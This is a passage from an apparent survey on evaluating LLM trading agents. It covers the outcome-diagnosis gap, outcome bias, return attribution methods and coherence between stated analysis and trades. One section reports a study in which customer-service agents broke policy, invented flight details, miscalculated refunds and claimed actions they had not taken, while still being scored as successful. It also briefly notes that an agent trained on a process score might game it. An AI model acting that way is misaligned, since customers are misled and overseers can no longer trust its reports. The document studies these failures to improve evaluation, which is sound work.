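A plausible diagnosis can lead to a useless repair. In the same month, a language model that reviewed the system proposed changing a setting for the end of the training period. The change would not have affected that date, because other settings determined it in the mode recorded at the time. According to their notes, the operators skipped the proposal.

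### The outcome-diagnosis gap

Liu and Chen call the general problem the outcome-diagnosis gap, which is the difference between what an outcome establishes and the strongest explanation of its cause that the evidence supports. Their subtitle, "Reality Is an Oracle, Not a Debugger", means that the market provides authoritative results without identifying the faulty part. They distinguish four levels of evidence.

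| Level | What it requires | What Liu and Chen could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observed outcome | A reliable record of the result | The account gained 11.1% over the year |
| 2. Symptom relative to a reference | A stated comparison, period and set of decisions | Recommendations lagged the eligible stocks in April and June |
| 3. Attribution to a subsystem | Records of what ran, and comparisons that separate the plausible alternatives | No subsystem identified |
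| 4. Root cause | An intervention, a natural experiment or a justified account of what would otherwise have happened | No cause identified |

They also define when evidence settles a claim. Let H(E) be the set of all histories compatible with evidence E, given some stated assumptions. E settles a claim C if C has the same truth value in every history in H(E). New evidence therefore helps only if it rules out histories that differ on whether C is true.

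An agent that lost 2% in the two-stock example could have done so in the same way as Agent 1, 2 or 3, and the account statement can't distinguish between them. Evidence that the agent held B rules out Agent 3. Evidence that it read the filings correctly also rules out Agent 1, which leaves Agent 2's allocation fault.

Even a complete history doesn't show what would have happened if a decision had been different. In the example, we can easily calculate that a correct allocation would have earned 6%, because the prices are known and the agent's trades don't affect them. But in QuantPits, a different recommendation in March would also have changed the holdings, cash and human choices in later weeks.

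The case covers only one system, and Liu and Chen chose the periods to examine after seeing the results. The missing software records were also avoidable. Liu and Chen propose linking every recommendation to saved copies of the code, settings and data behind it, and every order to a recommendation or a human substitution. They haven't tested whether this would improve diagnosis. Their case is good evidence that a year of returns wasn't enough to reveal the cause, but weaker evidence that better records would have revealed it.

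### Successful tasks with faulty procedures

Agent 4's lucky success has parallels outside trading. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) studies customer-service agents, which are easier to check because they have a written policy to follow. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. Success on a task depends mainly on whether the final bookings or orders are correct.

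Cao and colleagues then removed every success in which the agent broke the policy, misstated it, misreported data, claimed to have done something it hadn't, ignored the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered. The table gives success rates before and after.

| Model | Shop, before | Shop, after | Airline, before | Airline, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
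| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved a violation, depending on the model and the setting. In the shop setting, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the ordinary measure but lower once successes with violations were excluded.

The models also failed in different ways in tasks that the benchmark had marked as successful. In the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common violation was taking an action that the policy didn't allow. It also repeatedly failed to do what it had promised a customer. Kimi-K2-Thinking mostly misstated the policy, while Mistral-Large-3 most often misreported data, for example by miscalculating refunds or inventing flight details. A check on refund arithmetic would help Mistral-Large-3 but would do little for an agent that doesn't do what it promised.

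The percentages depend on the grading. A badly worded statement of the policy counts as much as a forbidden refund, so counting only serious violations would lower them. GPT-5 was the judge, including for its own work. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, but this doesn't show how many violations it missed.

A method that compares what an agent sees, says and does can't detect faulty reasoning that happens to produce correct output. For example, a trading agent could pass every check if it misread a filing, didn't write down its interpretation, and still bought the right stock.

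### Outcome bias

Evaluators who can see an agent's decisions may still judge them by their results. This tendency, called outcome bias, can occur even when the evaluator knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, demonstrated outcome bias in a series of experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case was a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died. Among all pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the students rated the success higher in 44% and the failure higher in 9%.

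People judging medical cases might suspect that the physician knew more than the description mentions, so another experiment used monetary gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated decisions about these gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Participants rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

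Their ratings also depended on how the gambles that the man declined would have turned out. Taking the certain $200 earned an average rating of 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. An evaluator might similarly mark down a trading agent for missing a rally that it had no reason to expect.

People showed the bias even when they believed that outcomes shouldn't count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the medical experiment whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no had still rated successes higher. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect. Even among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count, ratings of successes and failures differed by 0.64 standard deviations. The effect may be larger partly because the replication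 showed the two versions of each case to different people. In the original experiment, participants saw both versions, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

The bias also extends to decisions by software. In an experiment reported in *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), people rewarded or penalised an agent who had invested on their behalf. The investment's results influenced these rewards and penalties whether the agent made the decision personally or left it to an algorithm.

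Baron and Hershey suggest that a result draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm. If a patient dies after surgery, for example, people think more about the risk of operating. Their evidence is mixed, since they found this shift in attention in only some groups of cases. If this explanation is right, a developer who knows that Agent 1 lost money will search its reading of the filings for mistakes, but may not notice the same misreading by Agent 4 because that agent made 6%.

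Baron and Hershey give two cases in which outcomes are fair evidence about a decision. In the first, the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, so a bad result is a reasonable ground for suspicion. A developer who has a return but no trace is in this position. In the second, the evaluator can learn about probabilities from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions. If an agent gives hundreds of signals a confidence of 0.7 and only half are correct, the agent is overconfident. But it is a mistake to read a complete trace and then lower the grade of one decision because the price happened to fall.

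### The case for judging by returns alone

Investors are paid in returns, so most would prefer an agent that makes money for reasons nobody understands to one that follows the textbook and loses money. Grading the process also requires a theory of good investing, on which experts disagree. One evaluator may penalise an agent for holding only three stocks, while another may see this as a sign of conviction. Returns can be measured without settling such disagreements, and a method that no evaluator would have approved can still earn a high return.

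*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that markets select firms by their results. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led to the result. In the paper's example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road. Selection by results can therefore favour a good route even if nobody understands why it is good.

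Alchian also recognised the role of luck. He described a game in which two million people pair off and toss coins, each pair stopping once the early winner loses the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A long run of success may therefore require no skill if enough players started.

Judging people by their process can also make them perform worse. For *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues ran a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 people and up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. Everyone received the same training and was then randomly assigned to a group held accountable for accuracy, for the quality of their process, or for both.

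The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and computed the Brier score, a measure of squared error that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The group judged on accuracy scored 0.277, the group judged on process scored 0.330, and the group judged on both scored 0.297. Half of the process score came from counts of activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included. A better process score might have narrowed the gap. However, forecasters judged on process were better at sharing knowledge that improved other people's forecasts.

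This is evidence for judging by outcomes, but the outcomes were much more specific than a portfolio return, which combines many decisions. Each forecaster learned how individual predictions had turned out, about three times a month on average, and could connect each result to the reasoning behind it. The experiment supports giving feedback on each forecast more than it supports judging an agent by its final return.

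There is a theoretical argument too. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that an employer can be worse off by observing what an expert does as well as how it turns out. In his example, the correct action is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and half the experts are able. Able experts always recognise when 1 is correct but guess when 0 is correct, and the others always guess. If the employer sees only whether the decision was right, experts follow their own judgement and are right with probability

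½ × ¾ + ½ × ½ = 5/8.

If the employer also sees the action, choosing 1 makes an expert look able, because able experts choose it more often. An expert whose judgement favours 0 now has a reason to choose 1 anyway. Following one's judgement is no longer a stable strategy, and the employer gets the right decision only half the time and learns nothing about who is able.

The experts in Prat's model care about their reputation, and their pay can't depend directly on what the employer observes. Prat cites an earlier result by Bengt Holmström that more information never hurts an employer who can write it into the contract. A trading agent could face a similar pressure to conform if developers trained or selected it on a process score, and it might also learn to game the score. Reading a trace afterwards to find a bug creates no such pressure unless developers later train the agent on their assessment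 of the trace.

### Selecting an agent and repairing one

These arguments are strongest when someone has to choose between finished agents. An investor needs to know which agent will earn the most at an acceptable risk. If Agents 1 and 2 will always hold the same stocks, the investor has no reason to prefer either, and it doesn't matter whether the error was a misread filing or a misassigned weight.

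Developers need to know which stage failed, because they might otherwise spend a month improving the reading skills of an agent that already reads well. Alchian's account of selection doesn't help with this. In his example, travellers who run out of petrol learn that they took the wrong road, but not which road was right.

Process evidence can still help an investor when the record of returns is too short to be informative. Agent 4 and the sound agent both earned 6%, but an investor who saw Agent 4's order would have good reason to expect worse results from that agent in future. The investor is using process evidence to predict returns, and should abandon it if it predicts them badly. A developer looking for a fault needs process evidence even if they already know the long-run return.

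### Where the argument fails

Developers don't always need to know which stage failed. A developer who plans to replace the entire agent needs to know only whether the new one is better. Training an agent end to end on its returns adjusts all the stages together, which can work if there are enough trading periods to learn from.

An evaluator can also identify a fault from the return when few faults are possible. In Qian and colleagues' trading arena, agents chose only the direction of each trade, so a poor return couldn't come from choosing the wrong position size. In the two-stock example, a 6% loss from a single purchase would indicate a fault in risk control, because no position within the limits could lose that much, though there could also be a second fault elsewhere.

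The most important exception is when a developer can change one stage at a time and run the agent repeatedly. Suppose a new allocation stage improves an agent's average return by 2 percentage points, and returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. With n independent runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 5√(2/n). With 50 runs of each, that is 1 point, so the improvement is two standard errors. Returns then help to locate the fault, because the developer knows which stage changed. Stage substitution relies on this principle.

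Changing one stage at a time can still give misleading results when faults interact. Suppose Agent 4 consistently swaps the two tickers. These are its returns with each combination of repairs.

| | Tickers swapped | Tickers correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Filings misread** | +6% | −2% |
| **Filings read correctly** | −2% | +6% |

Making either repair alone turns a 6% gain into a 2% loss, so a developer who kept only the changes that raised the return would leave both faults in place. Averaged over the two ticker settings, correcting the analysis appears to make no difference. The developer has to test the stages in combination, and five stages with an old and a new version each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

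Such experiments also need a market that can be rerun. Backtests can repeat a period, but they still have the problems of shared prices and leaked information. With real money, each period can be traded only once. Liu and Chen could replay approximate versions of their trades on past prices, but they couldn't trade the same spring again from March with different software.

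## Splitting a return into the contributions of separate decisions

An evaluator who can't rerun an account can still split its return into parts using records of what it held and how prices moved. Investment firms have done this for decades to judge human managers, and they call it performance attribution. The parts add up to the return, and each measures the result of one kind of decision.

### Sector weights and stock choices

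Brinson, Hood and Beebower (1986), in *Determinants of Portfolio Performance*, published the best-known split. It compares a portfolio with a benchmark, a reference portfolio that has a set weight in each sector or type of asset. Let wᵢ and rᵢ be the benchmark's weight and return in sector i, and Wᵢ and Rᵢ the agent's. The agent beats the benchmark by

Σ WᵢRᵢ − Σ wᵢrᵢ.

Writing Wᵢ as wᵢ + (Wᵢ − wᵢ) and Rᵢ as rᵢ + (Rᵢ − rᵢ), then multiplying out, gives three terms:

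- allocation = Σ (Wᵢ − wᵢ) rᵢ
- selection = Σ wᵢ (Rᵢ − rᵢ)
- interaction = Σ (Wᵢ − wᵢ)(Rᵢ − rᵢ)

Allocation is the gain from holding more of some sectors and less of others. Selection is the gain from picking better stocks within each sector. Interaction is positive when the agent has extra money in the sectors where it also picks well. (The 1986 paper uses the names "timing" for allocation and "other" for interaction.)

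Suppose an agent trades two sectors.

| | Benchmark weight | Agent's weight | Sector's return | Return of agent's stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 50% | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| Energy | 50% | 30% | −2% | −2% |

Combining each set of weights with each set of returns gives four portfolios.

| | Sector returns | Returns of agent's stocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark weights** | 4.0% | 1.5% |
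| **Agent's weights** | 6.4% | 2.9% |

The agent earned 2.9%, 1.1 points less than the benchmark. Allocation contributed 6.4 − 4.0 = +2.4 points, selection 1.5 − 4.0 = −2.5, and interaction the remaining −1.0. The agent was right to favour technology but chose poor technology stocks, and its large stake in the sector made that mistake more expensive.

The interaction term belongs to both decisions. An evaluator can report it separately, add it to selection, or divide it equally between the two. For two decisions, dividing it equally gives the same answer as the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result.

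These terms don't match an agent's decision stages exactly. The sector weights come from the signal and allocation stages together, and an order with the wrong ticker would count as poor selection if that company were in the same sector as the intended one.

Brinson and colleagues applied the method to 91 large American pension plans from 1974 to 1983. The average plan earned 9.01% a year, while its benchmark would have earned 10.11%. Allocation lowered the average return by 0.66 percentage points a year, selection by 0.36 and the remainder by 0.07. The effect of selection varied much more between plans, from a gain of 3.60 points a year to a loss of 2.90.

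The researchers didn't know the weights each plan had intended to hold, so they used its average weights over the ten years as the benchmark. A plan that held too few stocks throughout the decade would therefore show no allocation error.

### Signals and positions

When an agent scores hundreds of stocks, the quality of its scores can be evaluated separately from how it acts on them. A formula from investment research relates both to the information ratio (IR), the expected active return divided by its standard deviation. The active return is what remains of the return after removing market movements the investor wasn't trying to forecast.

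The information coefficient (IC) measures signal quality as the correlation, across stocks, between the forecasts and the returns that follow. Breadth (BR) is the number of independent forecasts in a year. In 1989, Richard Grinold proposed that the information ratio (IR) equals IC × √BR.

Clarke, de Silva and Thorley (2006), in *The Fundamental Law of Active Portfolio Management*, show where this comes from. Suppose the active returns of N stocks are uncorrelated and stock i has a standard deviation of σᵢ. The investor gives each stock a score Sᵢ, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the stocks, and converts it into a forecast:

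αᵢ = IC × σᵢ × Sᵢ.

The best positions are proportional to αᵢ/σᵢ². The portfolio's expected return is then proportional to Σ αᵢ²/σᵢ², and its standard deviation to the square root of that sum. Dividing one by the other gives

IR = √(Σ αᵢ²/σᵢ²) = IC × √(Σ Sᵢ²) = IC × √N.

Agents rarely hold these ideal positions. They may be unable to bet on falling prices, for example, or have a cap on each holding. The transfer coefficient (TC) measures how far the positions follow the forecasts. It is the correlation between αᵢ/σᵢ and σᵢ times the position in stock i, measured relative to the benchmark. With this term included, the formula becomes

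IR ≈ TC × IC × √BR.

Suppose two agents have the same signals, with an IC of 0.05 and a breadth of 400. With ideal positions, each would have an information ratio of 0.05 × √400 = 1. If their transfer coefficients are 0.6 and 0.2, their information ratios are 0.6 and 0.2 instead. A developer who saw only the returns might discard the weaker agent's signals, although they are as good as the stronger agent's.

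The two coefficients also distinguish between faults in the earlier example, where stock A rises and stock B falls. With only two stocks, each correlation is either 1 or −1.

| Agent | Fault | IC | TC | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Misreads the filings | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | Assigns the weight to the wrong stock | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | Misreads the filings and swaps the tickers | −1 | −1 | 1 |

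Computing the IC requires the agents' forecasts as well as their holdings.

Measuring the coefficients directly can also be faster than waiting for returns. At an information ratio of 0.6, the expected t-statistic of the returns takes about 11 years to reach 2, and at 0.2 it takes 100 years. An IC of 0.05 reaches the same expected t-statistic in four years at a breadth of 400, because 1,600 independent observations give a standard error of about 1/√1600, or 0.025. The transfer coefficient doesn't require later prices, so an evaluator with the agent's forecasts, positions and risk estimates can compute it after a single decision round.

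Four years is still a long wait, and real signals can be weaker or less stable than the one in this example. Zhang, Guo and Cao (2020), in *Information Coefficient as a Performance Measure of Stock Selection Models*, warn that the IC of a realistic model is hardly different from zero and often highly volatile.

A low transfer coefficient isn't necessarily a fault. Ordinary investment limits often reduce it to between 0.3 and 0.8, and a developer may want those limits for safety.

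Clarke and colleagues also split an actual month's return. They built a portfolio of 21 national stock markets for September 2004, with no bets on falling prices and a cap on how far each weight could differ from the benchmark. The transfer coefficient was 0.67. The portfolio beat its benchmark by 0.41 points, of which they assigned 0.21 to the signal and 0.20 to noise from the limits. The forecasts were random numbers chosen to illustrate the calculation, so the 0.21 points were luck, even though the formula correctly assigned them to the signal.

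Breadth is hard to measure because forecasts are rarely independent. An agent that buys 20 banks because it expects interest rates to rise has made closer to one forecast than 20. *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management* (Menchero, 2017) notes that earlier versions of the formula offered no way to determine breadth for realistic portfolios. The formula is safer for comparing two versions of an agent on the same stocks than for predicting what either will earn.

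### Testing allocators on the same evidence

A developer can also separate signals from positions experimentally, by saving one set of forecasts and giving it to several allocators. *OpenPM* does this with stocks from the S&P 500. Six analyst agents score up to 50 stocks from −1 to 1 and attach a confidence to each score. A separate model, the constructor, then sets the portfolio weights. It can choose at most 20 stocks and put at most 10% of the portfolio in each.

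The experiment used two sets of analysts, one running on DeepSeek-V3.2 and the other on GPT-5. Five constructors received identical copies of the analysts' output. Each bought a portfolio on 2 March 2026 and held it until 1 May. For comparison, a simple rule put equal amounts in the 20 stocks with the highest combined scores. The table gives average returns over three runs of the analysts.

| Who set the weights | DeepSeek-V3.2 analysts | GPT-5 analysts |
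|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight rule | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5 | 7.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 5.1% |

*OpenPM* gives only weak evidence for its conclusion that the quality of the analysts matters more than the choice of constructor. All five constructors did better with the GPT-5 analysts, by 4.4 to 8.9 points, but the gap between the best and worst constructors was about 7 points with either set of analysts.

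The two stages also interacted strongly. The baseline combined DeepSeek analysts with the equal-weight rule. Changing only the analysts to GPT-5 lowered the return by 0.8 points, and changing only the constructor to GPT-5 lowered it by 1.0 point, so a developer who tested each change separately would have rejected both. Changing both together raised the return by 4.5 points, which is 6.3 points more than the sum of the separate effects.

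These portfolios started on the same day and traded the same market for two months, so a few strong stocks could have produced the pattern. The experiment supports the claim that the stages can be tested separately more strongly than the claim that one matters more.

*Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026) isolates an earlier stage, the interpretation of economic data. It gives a language model and a fixed rule the same data and passes their limited adjustments to the same portfolio formula, so any difference in return comes from that stage.

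### Execution and implementation shortfall

Poor execution can lose the gains from a good decision. In 1988, the economist André Perold proposed measuring this loss by comparing the real portfolio with a paper portfolio that trades immediately and without costs, at the price when the decision was made. He called the difference the implementation shortfall.

Suppose an agent decides to buy 1,000 shares at $50. It buys only 600 of them, at $50.20, and pays $10 in fees. The price then rises to $52. The paper portfolio gains $2,000, while the real one gains 600 × $1.80 − $10 = $1,070, so the shortfall is $930.

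| Source of shortfall | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Worse price | 600 × $0.20 | $120 |
| Fees | | $10 |
| Unfilled shares | 400 × $2 | $800 |

Most of the loss came from shares the agent never bought, which would not appear in a list of fees. If the price had fallen to $48 instead, not buying those shares would have saved $800. The $130 in price and fee costs would be the same in either case, so it is a steadier measure of execution than the full shortfall.

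Many simulations of trading agents omit part of this loss. *OpenPM* makes the agent buy at the price sellers ask and sell at the price buyers offer, but it fills every order completely and ignores the orders' effect on the market. Under these assumptions, trading costs were negligible for portfolios that traded once. When trading daily, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max bought and sold more than 40 times the value of their portfolios in two months and lost about 1.7 and 2.5 points to costs. The allocation stage may have caused the frequent trading, although the cost appears at execution.

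The simulated time of each trade also affects the results. *FORESIGHT-9* (2026), a benchmark for trading agents, measured how much its results depended on price movements on the day of each decision. Across 18 runs, the effect averaged −0.8 percentage points but ranged from −4.8 to +4.6.

### Market, style and stock selection

Factor attribution groups stocks by characteristics that tend to affect returns, rather than by sector. These characteristics include how much a stock's price has risen recently and how much it fluctuates. An agent that buys volatile stocks may do well simply because volatile stocks are rising.

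*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this method in KTD-Fin, a benchmark based on the CSI 300 index of Chinese stocks. Ten language models each started with one million yuan and traded in a simulated market from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. They had tools for finding and comparing stocks but saw only prices, trading volumes and figures derived from them, not news or company accounts.

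Most of the period came before the models' training ended, so Zhu and colleagues replaced each stock's name with an invented label and each date with a numbered day. The software translated the labels in the agents' requests into real names to fetch the data, then replaced the names again before returning it.

To test the disguise, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify 200 combinations of stock and date. No model found the stock with its first guess more than 3.0% of the time. With five guesses, the best model found the stock 10.2% of the time, compared with under 2% for random guesses from the index. No model identified both the stock and the approximate date in more than 1.5% of cases.

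Hiding the names changed the agents' stated reasons. When a model could see the names, it recommended the distiller Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader", although nothing in its data described the company's business. With the names hidden, it discussed only recent returns and volatility. Hiding names may also change how agents trade. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.7 traded more than three times as much with names and dates hidden.

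For each day t, Zhu and colleagues estimated

rᵢ,ₜ = f₀,ₜ + Σₖ xᵢ,ₖ,ₜ₋₁ λₖ,ₜ + εᵢ,ₜ.

In this equation, rᵢ,ₜ is the return of stock i on day t, f₀,ₜ is the part common to all stocks, and xᵢ,ₖ,ₜ₋₁ measures how strongly the stock had characteristic k before that day. The regression estimates λₖ,ₜ, the return associated with the characteristic, and leaves εᵢ,ₜ, the part specific to the stock. Multiplying each part by the agent's weights and adding up the results over the period gives the agent's market, style and selection returns. The regression used nine characteristics, including year-long price trends, volatility and how easily the stock trades.

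The table gives the contributions in percentage points, averaged over several runs. Turnover is the annual value of purchases and sales divided by the portfolio's value.

| Model | Market | Style | Selection | Total | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 | 51.8 | 32 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 70.3 | 32 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 | 53.3 | 14 |
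| MiniMax-M2.7 | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 | 48.6 | 44 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 | 33.3 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 | 36.9 | 14 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 | 23.4 | 101 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 | 18.6 | 73 |
| GLM-5.1 | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 | 5.1 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 | 85 |

Five of the ten agents had a higher ordinary return than the index, which rose 36.9%. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest ordinary return, 61.3%, but ranked sixth on selection. The ordinary returns are from each model's median run, while the totals above are averages, so the two differ. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agents' gains came largely from market and style exposure, with little evidence of skill at choosing stocks.

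Style, meaning the kind of stock an agent favoured, added to every agent's return, so it doesn't explain why the weakest agents failed. On average, the agents bought volatile stocks that had tended to rise during the trading day. Conventional machine-learning models tested on the same market chose less volatile stocks.

The selection column may also include trading costs, because the equation has no separate term for them. The four agents with the worst selection returns traded the most. The benchmark charged 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales, so a turnover of 100 costs about 10% a year, or 22 points over the whole period. If the split used returns after costs, as the totals suggest, costs would explain between a quarter and more than half of these four agents' selection losses. A developer would then want to make the agent trade less before improving its choice of stocks.

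### Selection, timing and running cost

An agent can choose a good stock and still lose money by buying it at the wrong time. To measure the effect of timing, an evaluator can compare the agent's return with that of a portfolio that holds the agent's average position throughout. Suppose a stock rises 4% in one week and falls 2% in the next. An agent that puts all its money in the stock for only the second week loses 2%. Its average position over the two weeks is half its money, and holding that position throughout would have earned 1%, ignoring compounding, so timing lowered its return by 3 percentage points.

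*RetailAgent* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used an exposure-adjusted measure of timing and found persistently negative results across several model families. Shuffling the order of an agent's recorded actions greatly reduced the effect, which suggests that the losses came from when the agents acted and not merely from how often they bought or sold.

*Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents TradeLens, a tool that also counts the cost of running the agent. It reconstructs what the agent did from its trading records, traces and settings, then links profits and costs to particular decisions. It is meant to show whether the language model's decisions earn enough extra profit to cover the cost of its reasoning, tools and memory. A rising market can make an agent profitable even if the model's decisions add nothing.

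Duan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 chose poor assets, while GLM-4.7's timing reduced its return. A developer might therefore improve how the DeepSeek agent compares stocks, but look at when the GLM agent enters and leaves its positions. Changing the amount of capital, the trading frequency or the agent's design mattered only because it made the agent's timing more or less valuable.

Running costs matter most for small accounts. *Track or Follow?* (2026) describes a trading system that reads news once a week. Each run costs $1.03 in language model fees, or about $54 a year, which is about 0.5% of a $10,000 account but only 0.005% of a $1 million account. An agent that calls an expensive model every few minutes could lose money after these costs even if its selection and timing are good.

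### Benchmarks, noise and causes

The choice of benchmark can change which decision appears to be at fault. In the two-sector example, allocation contributed +2.4 points against a benchmark split equally between technology and energy, but −1.2 points against one with 80% in technology and 20% in energy, although the agent made the same trades. The evaluator should therefore choose a benchmark before seeing the results, preferably one the agent was told to beat.

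Which factors to include in the regression is a similar choice. KTD-Fin counts gains from rising stocks as style, even if the agent worked out for itself that such stocks would do well. With fewer factors, some of that gain would count as selection. Zhu and colleagues call these exposures "passive", meaning that a simple rule could have earned the same returns, not that the agent made no decision.

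Splitting a return also leaves much of its noise in the separate terms. If the stock-specific part of an agent's return has a standard deviation of 10% a year, luck alone typically moves the total by about 15 points over KTD-Fin's 2.2 years. The gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on selection is about that large, so their order could easily be due to chance. The losses of GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 are much harder to explain by chance. In *Performance Attribution and the Accuracy of Detecting Timing and Selection Skills*, Plantinga simulated managers who had only timing skill or only selection skill and found that Brinson's measure of timing was very uncertain.

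Even a precise split doesn't show why a decision was bad. Agent 1 in the two-stock example would have a negative information coefficient whether it misread the filing, read last year's filing or invented a figure. A negative timing contribution could come from late news, a habit of chasing rising prices or a delay in sending orders.

*Track or Follow?* gets closer to the cause by splitting the decision instead of the return. Its agents turn news and other information into separate judgements, which a formula adds together to set each position. For every trade, the system produces a card showing how much each agent and news item contributed. Because the final step is a sum, these contributions add up exactly to the decision. A language model that goes straight from twenty articles to a portfolio provides no such breakdown. The card can show a developer which article led the agent to buy, but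 someone still has to check whether the agent understood the article.

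## Whether trades follow from the agent's stated analysis

An agent can understand an article correctly and still make trades that contradict it. Coherence is the agreement between an agent's stated analysis and its trades. The transfer coefficient measures something similar for agents that give numerical forecasts. But most language-model agents write their analysis in prose, so an evaluator has to compare that text with their orders.

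### Coherence and correctness

A decision's coherence does not determine whether it makes money. Four of the agents from the two-stock example cover every combination of coherence and profitability.

| | Trade follows the analysis | Trade contradicts the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Filings read correctly** | Sound agent: +6% | Agent 2: −2% |
| **Filings misread** | Agent 1: −2% | Agent 4: +6% |

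Agents 1 and 2 both lost 2%, but only Agent 2 made trades that didn't follow from its analysis, and reading filings better wouldn't fix that.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this kind of break a knowing-doing gap. It checks whether a model's written calculations identify the best option and whether the model then chooses it. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, similarly separated analysis from action in a longer task. Each agent managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, while hidden problems such as port congestion came and went. Every week it wrote down what it thought was happening and placed an order. A skill score of 0 matched a simple ordering rule that ignored all symptoms, and 1 matched a statistical policy that saw the same information as the agent but also knew the exact probabilities behind the simulation.

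Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each identified 84–88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their skill scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. The two models with negative scores identified problems slightly faster than the other two. They appear from their traces to have paid more for protection than it was worth, so teaching them to spot problems sooner would probably have helped little.

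Letting a model reason before it acts can sometimes fix a mismatch between its judgment and its action. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested models on tasks that all required an external tool. It measured how often a model judged the need for a tool correctly but acted wrongly, then subtracted how often it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for a version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly and 1.96 for a version that reasons first.

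Good reasoning scores don't guarantee good returns. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), extended debate between agents could lower returns even when a measure of reasoning quality was at its maximum. Reasons that make sense for each holding can also produce a bad portfolio. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026), two models allocated money among 51 American stocks every hour for 40 hours. Their explanations justified each holding separately without accounting for how closely some of the stocks moved together, and the risk-control layer cut those positions.

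### Five scores for a year of trading

*CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) measured the coherence of trading agents in a backtest and in live paper trading. In the backtest, five models started with $1 million and chose from about 72 large American stocks. They made 26 decisions, one every two weeks, from June 2025 to June 2026. Each model ran in a structured mode, where six specialist agents follow a fixed procedure, and in an autonomous mode, where one agent has all the tools and decides how to use them. Nine of the ten combinations of model and mode ran five times. In the live test, six newer models traded daily in both modes on 18 days in June and July 2026.

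Qu and Chen scored each agent on five axes:

- Coherence is the average of an agreement score and a judge model's score.
- Acuity measures whether the agent's proposed trades follow useful signals or distractions. It is the trades' rank correlation with a signal score minus their rank correlation with a noise score, which combines volatility and a short-term price indicator.
- Composure rewards agents that don't trade more when markets become volatile and that keep a consistent strategy.
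- Discipline rewards agents whose proposals stay within the limits without the software having to correct them.
- Reliability multiplies the share of rounds completed by the shares of outputs that had the right format and weren't cut off.

Each score becomes a percentile among the tested agents, and an agent's composite is the average of its five percentiles. The composite therefore depends on which other agents were tested, so adding a weak competitor can raise it. Acuity and discipline scores are comparable only between agents in the same mode.

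### The stating-versus-doing gap

The agreement score is the share of proposed trades whose direction matches the sign of the stock's signal score. The signal score is the sum of the stock's price trend over the past year, its latest earnings surprise and the sentiment of its news. If an agent proposes buying four stocks and three have positive signal scores, its agreement score is 0.75. Trading at random would give about 0.5.

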